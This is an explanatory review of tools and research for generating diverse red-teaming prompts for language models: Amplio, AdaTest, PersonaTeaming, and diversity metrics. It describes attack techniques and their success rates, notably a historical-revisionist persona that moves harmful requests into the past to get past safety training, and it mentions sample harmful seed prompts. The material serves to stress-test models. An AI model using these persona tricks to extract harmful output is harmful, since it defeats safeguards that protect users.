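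Six participants noticed concepts in the generated prompts that they hadn't asked for. One started with a question about spying on a partner, added concepts for surveillance, fraud and manipulation, and got a sentence about watching people's "phones and knees". The participant asked, "Why is it focusing on knees?" Another said that concepts close to the prompt's intent usually worked better, and that questions seemed to produce more unwanted concepts than statements did.

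One participant wanted to reduce the illegal activity in a prompt, then found another harmful concept farther down the list. They couldn't tell whether they had to change both or whether there were more harmful concepts. Another said, "I don't know what effect this action's going to have on the output." Participants said the unexpected results significantly lowered their quality and satisfaction scores for the method.

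Yeh and colleagues mention several possible causes, including errors left over from the inversion and SAE concepts that don't match people's own, but they didn't test each cause separately.

### Stray words and long steps

The knees most likely came from Vec2Text, since none of the three concepts relates to the body. The concepts had weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If they were unrelated to the parent and to one another, the new embedding would have a similarity of only 0.63 to the parent. The real concepts overlap, so the true figure will differ, but the new embedding was probably far from that of any real sentence. Vec2Text lost most of the original wording even when random noise left an embedding with a similarity of about 0.96 to the original.

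This would also explain why close concepts worked better. At a weight of 1, adding a concept with a similarity of 0.6 to the parent produces a point whose similarity to the parent is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for an unrelated concept. The remark about questions and statements is one person's unchecked impression.

Amplio could trace the source of a stray word by embedding Vec2Text's raw output and comparing it with the target $s'$. If the similarity is low, the inversion failed. If it is high but the sentence is still about the wrong thing, the target was wrong because of a problem with the concept vector or its label. Repeating the comparison after the grammar correction would show whether GPT-4o mini had changed the meaning. Amplio already embeds each finished sentence to place it on the map, so these checks would take little extra work.

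### How far to trust a label

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so someone has to work out what each feature detects. A language model that labels a feature from only a few strongly activating texts can easily pick a theme that is too broad or that those texts share by chance.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested labels for features of text embeddings. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated it most, along with some that didn't activate it, and had it write a label. They then gave a smaller model the label and six other abstracts, one at a time, three of which activated the feature. The smaller model rated its confidence that each abstract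 would activate the feature.

The correlation between its confidence and the truth was high for astronomy labels, with medians from 0.85 to 0.98 depending on the SAE, but the medians for computer science labels were only 0.65 to 0.71. The test also used only six abstracts per feature. SAEs with fewer features had higher scores, probably because broad themes are easier to name. But a broad theme gives a red teamer less control.

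Amplio's labels are probably less accurate than these, because a smaller model wrote them, apparently from activating texts alone, and because prompts are more varied than abstracts from a single field. A prediction test of this kind would score every concept, and Amplio could hide the lowest-scoring concepts or show each score next to the slider.

Newer work confirms that labels need checking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 features, close to the size of Amplio's, on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. They let GPT-4o mini mark a feature as "Unlabelable" if its top sentences had nothing clear in common. Most of the features they submitted got a coherent label, but they had submitted only those that overlapped least with the others.

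Some of their features respond to a word's spelling rather than its meaning. One responds to Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero. Another responds to both the Rosetta software and a school called Rosemont. The feature labeled "Cardinals, Religious Figures, Sports Teams" looks like another example. These labels accurately describe what the features detect, but no person would think of such a feature as one concept, so a user who adds it can't know which meaning will appear.

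Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much larger SAE with 65,536 features. Their SAE takes a language model's internal activations as input, so the results apply only loosely to Amplio. They tested whether its labels identified known differences between datasets, such as film genres or the tone of an answer. A language model gave each of the top five labels 1 point if it matched the true difference and half a point if it was related. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For answers in an organised tone, one top label was about question-and-answer transitions in educational content, which a user searching for "organised" might never find.

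The SAE was better at finding texts with a given property when the texts resembled its training data, which were chatbot conversations. Relabelling the features with examples from similar data improved the results further. A red team could do the same with its own prompts, at least for the concepts it uses most.

Jiang and colleagues also mention that about 4,000 of the features had no description, possibly because the company that released the SAE had removed many harmful ones. Removing them would be a sensible precaution for a public release, but a red team would lose some of the concepts it most needs. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own SAE.

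### Detecting a theme and producing it

A label that correctly describes which texts activate a feature may not describe the effect of adding that feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied this in small language models. They chose a feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers in which a model says it is not a person, and added it at different strengths while the model answered questions about itself. Without the added feature, 87.5% of the answers contained the disclaimer. At a moderate strength, the model often switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest strength the disclaimer disappeared completely. Many of the philosophical answers were partly incoherent. A second model switched more cleanly, from the disclaimer to sentences about "we".

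They also cite earlier work in which features rarely scored well at both detecting a theme and producing it. One remedy in that literature is to label each feature by its effect on the output. For Amplio, this would mean adding a concept to a few dozen titles, converting the results to text, and having a language model describe what changed. The label would then include any side effects of the inversion, which is useful because the user will get those too.

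These experiments changed a model's activations at every token, while Amplio changes one embedding once, so the same switches may not occur. But the experiments still suggest that a slider at 1 may have a different kind of effect than the same slider at 0.5, which would fit the participant's complaint that the effects were hard to predict.

### Concepts that come in families

The participant who found a second harmful concept on the list had encountered a general property of SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues found that related features form families, typically of five to seven features, with one broad parent and several narrower children. In Amplio, for example, a broad concept for games might have children for card games, board games and video games. If a user lowers only one of these concepts, the others keep games in the sentence.

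Some of the overlap is unavoidable because Amplio has 10,000 concepts in a space of 768 dimensions, where at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. In Shin and Kim's SAE, the average similarity between two features is only about 0.04, but that average includes millions of unrelated pairs, so it can be low even though some pairs are close. Amplio's second list consists of close neighbours by design.

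Adding two concepts from one family also moves the sentence farther than a user would expect. If two concepts have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the parent, adding both at full weight leaves a similarity of 0.47 to the parent, compared with 0.58 for two unrelated concepts. This may partly explain what happened to the question about the colleague, since the two added concepts were much alike.

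Combined changes can have effects that no single change has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features that overlapped little, with similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes intact. Suppressing all three produced recipes that were still grammatical but had placeholders in place of content. Random changes of the same overall size didn't have this effect. A user who tests each slider separately therefore can't be sure what a combination will do.

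O'Neill and colleagues tried changing whole families of related features at once in a search engine for papers. This was about as accurate as changing single features. Lowering a family worked better than rewriting the query in words, but raising one did not. They suggest that raising a general concept doesn't require raising all the narrower concepts under it. Amplio could therefore have one slider for removing a whole family and separate sliders for adding its members. However, only 23% to 41% of their features belonged to a clearly interpretable family, so many concepts would still need individual sliders.

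What counts as one concept depends on how many features the SAE has. A larger SAE tends to split a smaller one's features into several finer ones, and it also finds some that the smaller one missed. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that general text would need at least two to three times as many features as their SAEs, the largest of which had 12,288. By that standard, 10,000 features is few for all of Wikipedia, so some of Amplio's concepts probably merge ideas that a person would separate.

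### Steering a search and steering a sentence

The search experiment is the best evidence that the arithmetic itself works. For 50 queries in each field, O'Neill and colleagues switched off one feature that was active in the query and raised an unrelated one. A language model compared the search results from before and after the change, and picked the changed features from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. When the modified query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, accuracy was about 20% higher with the feature changes than with the rewriting.

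Shin and Kim report a similar effect, though only in individual cases. When they switched off an industrial safety feature in a query about updated safety guidelines for machine operators, the top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about changes to regulations moved up.

The comparison by O'Neill and colleagues favours the SAE in two ways. They used only features with very accurate labels, and they measured closeness to the original query with the same embeddings that the SAE edits. A rewritten query could therefore preserve the meaning well and still score lower. The evidence on steering language models is also mixed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a benchmark in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can perform better.

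When a modified embedding lies somewhere no sentence would, a search engine can still return readable papers, because it only retrieves documents that people wrote. Amplio has to produce a sentence for that exact point, which makes inversion the most likely explanation for the garbled results. Amplio could get around this by looking up the real sentences nearest to $s'$ in a large collection, such as the 2.8 million texts behind the safety-focused SAE, and offering them as they are or using them as models for a new sentence. Yeh and colleagues instead suggest adding the concepts inside a language model while it writes, but the results of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that this can also have unexpected effects.

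### Letting users define their own concepts

Participants often asked to add their own concepts. The red teamer who wanted Amplio to use the team's taxonomy hoped to generate more prompts in "this particular taxonomy category that I care about". A concept that covers parts of two categories is of little use to a team that reports its results by category.

A team that has already sorted its prompts can calculate a concept directly, without an SAE. It takes the average embedding of the prompts in a category, subtracts the average of the other prompts, and scales the difference to a length of 1:

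$$c=\frac{\bar e_{in}-\bar e_{out}}{\|\bar e_{in}-\bar e_{out}\|}$$

Suppose that titles on accessibility have an average embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and all other titles have an average of (0.6, 0.8). The difference is (0.2, −0.2), which scaled to length 1 gives the concept (0.707, −0.707). The subtraction cancels what the two groups share, such as the style of a conference title, and leaves what is distinctive about accessibility. It also keeps any accidental difference. If most of the accessibility titles are short, adding the concept will tend to make titles shorter. Pairs of titles that differ only in whether they mention accessibility would reduce this problem, but someone would have to write them.

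The other option is to connect the taxonomy to the concepts Amplio already has. Jiang and colleagues do something similar for search. They embed a description of the property they want, find the features whose labels are closest to it, and can have a language model rank these by relevance. In Amplio, a category could become a group of concepts controlled by a single slider. Users wouldn't have to search for related concepts themselves, but the group could include the wrong concepts if the labels were inaccurate.

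Yeh and colleagues also suggest studying interactive machine teaching, in which people guide a system step by step towards the results they want. A user might mark each child sentence as inside or outside the category, and Amplio could recalculate the concept from those marks. Whichever method a team uses, it can test a new concept by adding it to twenty or so unrelated parent sentences and counting how many of the children its own labellers put in the right category.

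## Generating prompts with a language model

Amplio's third method also starts from a parent sentence, but the user directs the change with a written instruction instead of sliders and arrows. The user can type the instruction or pick one from a list that a language model has written for that sentence. GPT-4o mini then writes up to ten new sentences in about six seconds. Amplio embeds them only afterwards, to place them on the map, so this method avoids the inversion errors that probably caused a prompt about surveillance to mention knees.

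In Yeh and colleagues' example, the instruction for the title about cards and ethics is to find alternative phrases that describe the card-based approach in various contexts. The new title begins "Implementing a card-driven framework to examine ethical considerations". It reads much better than the title about cardinals, but it only rewords the original. "Card-based" has become "card-driven", "exploring" has become "examine", and the subject is still AI and data visualization. This title would not raise a coverage score that ignores paraphrases.

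The instruction is part of the reason, since asking for alternative phrases encourages rewording. If the user had asked the model to keep the cards and the ethics but change the field, it might have written something like "Card Games for Discussing Ethics in Hospital Scheduling" (an invented title), which would at least be on a new subject.

### What the red teamers asked for

All 18 red teamers in the Apple study used at least one suggested instruction, and eight also wrote their own. Six said the suggestions were a good way to get started, and one hadn't expected them to fit the sentence so closely. Five people asked for changes in syntax, three for a different tone, three for a different main subject (such as another demographic group), and two for detail that made a request more specific.

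Syntax and tone are hard to change with the other two methods, because Amplio's concepts mostly describe topics and interpolation moves towards the whole meaning of a second sentence. An instruction to a language model can specify a grammatical form directly. Participants also wanted emojis, profanity and different dialects in their prompts, because real users write that way.

An instruction is also easier to correct than a slider. One participant said that when the output was surprising, they could go back to the instruction and see what they had done wrong. Fourteen of the 18 participants ranked this method the most useful of the three, although four people said their experience with language models may have influenced their preference.

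The main complaint was repetition. One participant found that the model "kept the sentence structure so similar", which matches what an interviewee told the researchers before they built the tool. Some of the instructions probably made this worse. One required syntactic variation, but also required every sentence to start with "Hey Assistant" and have more than one clause. Ten sentences that follow this instruction differ from the parent but closely resemble one another. A separate instruction for each child would avoid this. For example, one title could be a question, another a command, and a third could have a subtitle.

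### Refusals and softened prompts

Six participants found that the model refused some of their requests. Companies train models like GPT-4o mini to decline requests for harmful text, and these models can't always distinguish a red teamer's request from a malicious one. Refusals are presumably most common for the most harmful subjects, so a dataset expanded this way may still have too few prompts in the categories that matter most. A team could record each refusal with its category and write the missing prompts by hand.

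The model can also write the prompt but make it milder, which is harder to notice than a refusal. One participant took a question that asked for the most violent way to deal with a neighbour's dog, and told the model to use slang but "keep the same sentiment". The new version asks for the "wildest way to fix this". It uses slang but no longer asks for violence, and a target model could answer it safely with a joke. Yeh and colleagues present this as a successful example, so the change is evidently easy to miss. Anyone who uses the method should compare each child prompt with its parent to check that the harmful part of the request is still there.

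### AdaTest's select-and-propose loop

One participant wanted to try the generated prompts on the target model, which Amplio doesn't support. An older tool, AdaTest, does this in every round. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, designed it to split the work between a language model and a person. The language model can write hundreds of tests quickly, much faster than a person could. Many of them are invalid, but a person can tell at a glance which ones.

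A test in AdaTest is a text together with an expectation about the target's output, for example that a complaint about a restaurant should count as negative. The tests are sorted into a tree of topics and subtopics. The loop works on one topic at a time:

1. AdaTest picks several tests from the topic, seven by default, and joins them into a prompt. It favours tests on which the target did badly, but also aims for diversity and includes some randomness. The worst failures tend to go last, where they have the most influence on what the language model writes.
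2. The language model, GPT-3 in the paper, continues the pattern. AdaTest usually collects between 25 and 150 separate continuations.
3. AdaTest runs every proposal through the target model and gives it a failure score, such as the target's confidence in the wrong answer.
4. The user looks at the few proposals with the highest scores, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
5. The tests the user kept become possible examples for the next round.

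The user's choice of examples conveys what a good test is, so the user never has to explain it. In one session, a user testing a classifier that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral accepted four suggested complaints, one after another. The classifier handled "This is not good" correctly, with 0 confidence that it was positive. That confidence rose to 0.28 for a sentence about pizza, 0.60 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which was a serious failure.

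Ribeiro and Lundberg call this hill climbing, after search methods that repeatedly move to the best nearby option. It works well for finding more failures of a kind the user has already come close to. It is less suited to filling gaps, because the search stays near the tests that score well. A topic that isn't in the topic tree gets no tests unless someone thinks of it or the language model suggests it. If a topic is in the tree but empty, AdaTest can write tests for it by showing the model examples from nearby topics, labeled with their topic names.

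The loop would still be useful in Amplio, because Amplio's map can't show whether the target model has trouble with a thinly covered subject. For a red-teaming dataset, the failure score could be a judge's rating of the target's answer.

Old tests are also a good starting point for a new target. Ribeiro and Lundberg took a small tree of tests developed on Microsoft's sentiment classifier, ran it on Google's, and immediately found failures in most topics. One topic had none at first, but a single round of new suggestions produced some. Old tests are also a good starting point after developers retrain the target, because a fix can overcorrect. After the researchers trained a classifier to stop labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began labeling strongly worded ones as neutral too.

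### Turning experts' strategies into templates

AdaTest's users can steer the model only through examples, and they can't know which aspect of the examples it will imitate. Given three titles about card games for children, the model might write more about cards, more about children, or more titles of the same length. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) also expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity, because language models don't adequately represent the diversity of the real world. Their extended version, AdaTest++, adds a box for free-form requests such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also keeps the topic tree visible and shows the number of passed and failed tests in each topic, so users can see which topics they have barely explored.

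To find out what people should type into the box, the researchers watched six experts on algorithmic harm test a sentiment classifier. The experts usually started either from what they already knew, such as earlier findings that models handle negation poorly, or from a failure whose cause they tried to guess. For example, after the classifier labeled a sentence about a friend's wedding as positive, although the speaker hadn't been invited, one expert suspected that it would mislabel any sentence with a cheerful first half and a sad second half.

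Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five templates that users can edit. The examples in the table are invented versions for conference titles.

| What the user specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| A style and a subject | Write a playful title about accessibility |
| A phrase, a style and an example | Write a title with the phrase "card games" that is a question, such as "Can Card Games Teach Ethics?" |
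| A pattern with a blank to fill | Write titles of the form "Card Games for {a group of users}" |
| A selection of existing tests | Write titles similar to these three on sign-language keyboards |
| A field to divide into types | List the different subjects of papers on accessibility |

The pattern with a blank is useful for testing a suspected cause, because everything outside the blank stays the same. It resembles the fill-in templates that practitioners already use, except that the language model fills in the blank. The resulting prompts are repetitive, so they add little syntactic diversity.

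The last template is the most useful for finding missing subjects. It produces a list of topics that a team can compare with its dataset, as it would with a taxonomy. A language model generates the list in seconds but will omit topics it rarely writes about. The experts used the template for lists that are easy to check, such as ethnicities or controversial topics on Reddit.

AdaTest++ also lets users label a case "Not sure" instead of pass or fail. It moves these cases to a separate folder so that the user can review them together. This would help red teamers too, since people often change their minds about what counts as a failure as they see more examples.

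### Writing prompts as someone else

Templates specify what a prompt is about or how it is built. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, also specifies who is supposed to be writing it. A language model takes on a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and rewrites existing prompts as that person might. The method builds on *RainbowPlus*, which rewrites prompts to fit combinations of risk category and attack style.

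There are two kinds of persona. An expert persona describes someone skilled at getting harmful answers and gives their profession, background and often a motive. The two fixed examples are a political strategist and a historian who disputes accepted accounts of the past. An ordinary-user persona gives details such as age, religion, wealth and political views. The fixed examples are a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor.

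A persona gives the model more detail to draw on than a category label does. For example, a model told to ask the harmless question "How do I appeal a parking fine?" as a nurse who works night shifts might produce "I got a ticket outside the hospital at 4 a.m. after a double shift. What should I write to get it cancelled?" The persona changed the tone, the circumstances and the reason for asking, although the instruction mentioned none of them.

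Fixed personas are enough for a team that knows which users it wants to imitate. Otherwise, PersonaTeaming can generate new ones. For a prompt $x$ and a current persona $q$, the procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a new persona, $q_{new}$, of the chosen kind that should suit the prompt.
2. GPT-4o scores how well each persona suits the prompt, from 0 to 1. It considers the persona's background, behaviour, relevant skills, and whether the persona offers an unusual angle. Call this score $f$.
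3. The new persona replaces the current one if its score is at least as high:

$$q\leftarrow q_{new}\quad\text{if}\quad f(q_{new},x)\ge f(q,x)$$

Suppose the current persona for the parking question is a law student with a score of 0.8, and the new one is the nurse, also with 0.8. The nurse replaces the law student because ties go to the new persona. Deng and colleagues report that this rule keeps the search from settling on one high-scoring persona. Ties may well be common, since language models tend to give round scores.

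But the procedure compares the new persona only with the current one, so it doesn't check whether an earlier round already used a similar nurse. To fill gaps in a dataset, it would make sense to compare each new persona with all the earlier ones and reject near-copies.

### Results on six target models

Deng and colleagues tested the method on six target models, two each from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. They started from the same selection of up to 150 HarmBench prompts in every condition. The table gives averages over the six targets. The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

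| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (fixed) | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (fixed) | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (fixed) | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (fixed) | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

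The historical revisionist had the highest success rate, 68% above the baseline. This persona moves a harmful request into an earlier era, which evidently gets past the safety training of several models. A team could use it to find out quickly whether a target has this weakness, but many of the successful prompts are probably variations on one trick. The persona's diversity score is slightly below the baseline, which is consistent with this.

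Generated experts are the better choice for filling gaps because their success rate was 46% above the baseline and their diversity 7% above it, and no other condition clearly improved both. Generated ordinary users produced the most diverse prompts, but only seven more successes per thousand prompts than the baseline. That difference is too small to rely on when many of the prompts are variants of one another.

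The fixed ordinary-user personas were less effective than the baseline on average, though they worked better against the smaller models. Deng and colleagues write that these personas make the prompts substantially more diverse, but the figures support this only for the yoga instructor.

Even the yoga instructor's result is unstable. An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o as the only target, and the yoga instructor's diversity score was 0.54, below the baseline's 0.61. A single persona is a small sample, and the search proceeds differently with each target, so the results for generated personas are more informative than those for any fixed one.

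The earlier version also tested the personas without RainbowPlus's categories and styles. RainbowPlus alone had a success rate of 0.11. Adding generated experts raised it to 0.23, but with the experts alone it was 0.16. For ordinary users, removing the categories and styles lowered the rate from 0.15 to 0.08. The removal hardly changed the diversity scores, so the added diversity seems to come from the personas, while the success rate depends on both.

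Deng and colleagues suggest that details of a person's life make prompts more diverse and that explicit motives make them more successful. This is plausible, but their expert and ordinary-user personas differ in both life details and motives. A fair test would give the yoga instructor persona a strong motive, change nothing else, and repeat the comparison.

The diversity score counts only shared words, so a persona who mentions her children and her garden can raise the score even if the underlying request stays the same. The researchers also used an embedding-based measure, which compares how the successful prompts differ from their starting prompts. Generated personas of ordinary users scored highest on that measure too, so the variety isn't purely a matter of vocabulary. But neither measure shows whether the prompts cover more kinds of harm.

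The success rates are also less reliable because GPT-4o wrote the personas and prompts, judged whether the answers were unsafe, and was one of the six targets. If it mistakes a certain kind of story for a harmful answer, a persona that elicits such stories will look more effective than it is. The baseline used the same judge, which makes the comparison fairer, but the error could still favour some personas over others. Having people rate a few hundred answers from each condition would resolve much of this problem. The targets also date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

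### Stereotypes and missing personas

A language model asked to write as a retired farmer or a recent immigrant may write what other people imagine such a person would say. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas are sometimes fairly stereotypical. Stereotyped prompts are offensive, and they test the target model poorly because they don't reflect how members of the group really write.

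The researchers recommend describing a persona by what the person does and their situation, rather than by what their group is supposedly like. For example, "works nights and cares for a parent" is better than a list of demographic labels. When the stakes are high, they recommend that people from the community review or help write the persona. They also recommend that reports include the personas that failed to draw unsafe answers. Otherwise the results can read like a ranking of which groups make the best attackers, when the purpose is to check that the target responds equally safely to everyone.

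A set of personas can also have gaps. They are easy to find among ordinary-user personas, which all have the same fields, because a team can count how many personas have each combination of values. The fields also limit who the set includes. In their instructions, Deng and colleagues ask for a state, Hispanic origin, and a party that must be Democrat, Republican or Independent, so a pool generated this way contains few if any people from outside the United States, however many personas it has.

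The instructions also have to state, partly in capitals, that the persona is an ordinary person, because the researchers found that language models otherwise tend to fall back on expert attackers. Personas are meant to reduce the tendency towards familiar output, but that tendency also affects how a model writes the personas.

### How alike the outputs really are

*PRISM* (2026) describes the general problem of mode collapse, in which a language model's answers concentrate on a small set of familiar ones after it is trained to be an assistant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of this to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate answers during training to prefer text that feels familiar. Changing how the model samples words may not be enough, because it has already learned this preference.

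*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims more broadly that different models also give similar answers. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models 50 times each to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". If this is typical, a red team can't avoid the repetition by switching to another company's model.

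Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and got different results. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. The answers contained 37 different metaphors, most of them rare. Much of this variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors in one answer. The river appeared in 85.1% of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor.

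Schaeffer and colleagues also question how the original paper measured similarity. It treated answers as converging when their embeddings had a cosine similarity above about 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Nobody has yet compared the models with people answering the same prompts.

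The same caution applies to child sentences. Ten generated titles about card games will always have fairly similar embeddings, so the useful comparison is with ten human-written titles on the same topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarise the spread of ideas with an effective number, calculated from the share $p_i$ of each idea:

$$N_{eff}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

If seven of ten child titles are about museums and one each is about schools, hospitals and farms, the effective number of subjects is about 2.6. It would be 4 if the four subjects were equally common. The effective number for the answers with a single metaphor was 1.86.

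A model that gives one dominant idea and many rare ones is more useful to a red team than one whose answers form only two clusters, because it can produce the rare ideas. But repeating the same question is a slow way to get them, since an idea that appears in 1% of answers takes about 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increases the measured diversity, contrary to *Artificial Hivemind*'s conclusion that low diversity has to be fixed through training.

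### Asking for several answers at once

In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique from 2025, the user asks a model for a list of answers and a probability for each. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for five jokes produces four besides the one the model would usually give if asked for only one.

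A red teamer can keep the whole list, with no reason to draw just one answer from it. The less probable answers are likely the most useful, since the dataset may already contain the obvious ones. The probabilities are just numbers the model writes, so treating them as a rough ranking is safer.

Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a simpler request for all answers at once, using simple questions that have many possible answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers that two models covered when they could give up to 100 answers. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

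| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| List in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List in the system prompt, with probabilities (the original Verbalized Sampling prompt) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in one. With both models, the original technique covered less than the simple list, so a team can reasonably start with the simple list. These questions have factual or short answers, though, and a list of a hundred full prompts might get worse sooner.

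*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists other ways to get more varied output without retraining, such as putting random strings into the prompt, asking in several languages, and changing how the model picks each word. Min-p sampling, an example of the last, is the method *Artificial Hivemind* tried when it concluded that prompting and sampling weren't enough. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p sampling doesn't increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence against the other methods.

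Most of this research measures how varied the ideas are, but the red teamer at Apple complained about sentence structure. Asking for a list helps vary the structure only if the request mentions structure. For the title about cards, a user could ask for ten titles on ten different subjects, each with a different grammatical form, and include the existing titles about cards so the model can avoid them. If several new titles still follow the same pattern, the user can rule out that pattern in the next request.

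## Checking which generated prompts to keep

Yeh and colleagues report that the red teamers who tried Amplio generated about 68 prompts each on average and deleted about three, or 5%. The sessions left little time for pruning, and some of the prompts they kept were probably bad tests, given the complaints about joined sentences and stray words. A team that plans to run its prompts on every new model should be stricter, because a bad prompt wastes time on each run and distorts the results.

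### Five checks in order

The order of the checks matters because the later ones give misleading results for prompts that should have failed an earlier one. For example, a garbled sentence passes the near-duplicate check because it resembles nothing in the dataset.

| Check | What software can do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt make sense? | Flag text that looks garbled | Decide |
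| Does it still test the intended risk? | Suggest a risk category | Decide |
| Is it a near-duplicate? | Measure distances and group near-copies | Set the threshold and read borderline pairs |
| Does it fill the chosen gap? | Compare it with the reference set | Read a sample |
| What does the target model do with it? | Run it several times and rate the answers | Check a sample of the ratings |

Software can also delete exact copies before anyone starts reading.

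Garbled text is usually hard for a language model to predict, so software can flag it by measuring predictability. But this check can flag slang, dialect and spelling mistakes, which red teamers want in their prompts. It can also miss nonsense from Amplio, because GPT-4o mini corrects the grammar after an inversion and can turn a failed inversion into a fluent sentence that means nothing.

It is harder to tell whether a prompt still tests the intended risk. In one experiment in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a program made small changes to image captions to make an image generator fail, but some changes altered the caption's meaning. The generator then correctly drew what the new caption described, so the test was invalid. For example, if a change turns "a dog on a beach" into "a hog on a beach" (an invented example), a picture of a hog isn't a failure. To prevent this, the paper forbids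 changes that introduce new dictionary words. That works for tiny edits but would rule out most augmentation, which is meant to add new words. A person therefore has to read the prompt, preferably naming the risk it tests before seeing the parent prompt or the intended category.

A prompt can look harmless and still test a risk. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studies innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe images. In one example, a two-word prompt about a Friday religious service produced images of members of only one faith. A reviewer who discarded every harmless-looking prompt would lose these, so whoever adds one should note the failure they expect.

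### Counting shared words

Deng and colleagues scored the diversity of their persona prompts as 1 minus Self-BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference translation. Self-BLEU compares the texts in a dataset with one another in the same way. In the simplest version, which counts single words, the Self-BLEU of two texts of equal length is the share of words they have in common.

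The invented titles "Card Games for Teaching Ethics" and "Card Games for Museum Visitors" have five words each and share three, so

$$1-\text{Self-BLEU}=1-\frac{3}{5}=0.4$$

The lexical distance defined earlier is 4/7, or about 0.57, for the same pair, because it divides by the number of distinct words across both titles, which is seven. Scores from the two measures therefore aren't comparable.

Many versions of Self-BLEU compare each text with all the others at once. A word then counts as shared if it occurs anywhere else in the dataset, so the diversity score tends to fall as the dataset grows. Comparing the score for 100 prompts with the score for 1,000 would therefore be unfair.

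### Measuring distance to the parent and the nearest prompt

Embeddings provide two other simple measures. For a child sentence $c$ with parent $p$ in a dataset $D$, they are

$$d_{parent}(c)=1-\cos(c,p)\qquad\qquad d_{near}(c)=\min_{x\in D}\,\bigl(1-\cos(c,x)\bigr)$$

If the parent is (1, 0), another existing title is (0.6, 0.8), and the child is (0.8, 0.6), then the child is 0.20 from its parent but only 0.04 from the other title. A tool that compared children only with their parents would count this child as new, even though it is very close to a title already in the dataset.

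Unlike the search for isolated prompts, this check should compare each generated prompt with its closest neighbour, because a single near-copy makes the generated prompt redundant.

Word overlap and embedding distance can both be badly wrong. The table below compares three invented titles with the parent "Card Games for Teaching Ethics". The word-overlap scores are exact, but the embedding distances are made up, though plausible.

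| Generated title | 1 − Self-BLEU | Distance to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| "Learning Morality Through Deck Play" | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| "Card Games for Teaching Surgery" | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| "Ethics Knees Card of Tuesday" | 0.6 | 0.70 |

The first title has the highest word score even though it is a paraphrase, and the third has the greatest embedding distance even though it is nonsense. Most people would keep the title about surgery, which ranks first on neither measure. Its word score is low because it keeps its parent's card-game setting, although its subject is new.

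The same problems affect real comparisons. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the yoga instructor persona raised the average word score but left both embedding-based measures unchanged.

### The Vendi Score

Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng's Vendi Score measures the effective number of distinct items in a dataset. It resembles the effective number of ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors about time, but it doesn't require sorting the texts into groups first.

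The calculation starts from a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of texts, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones. For two identical titles and one unrelated title, the table is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

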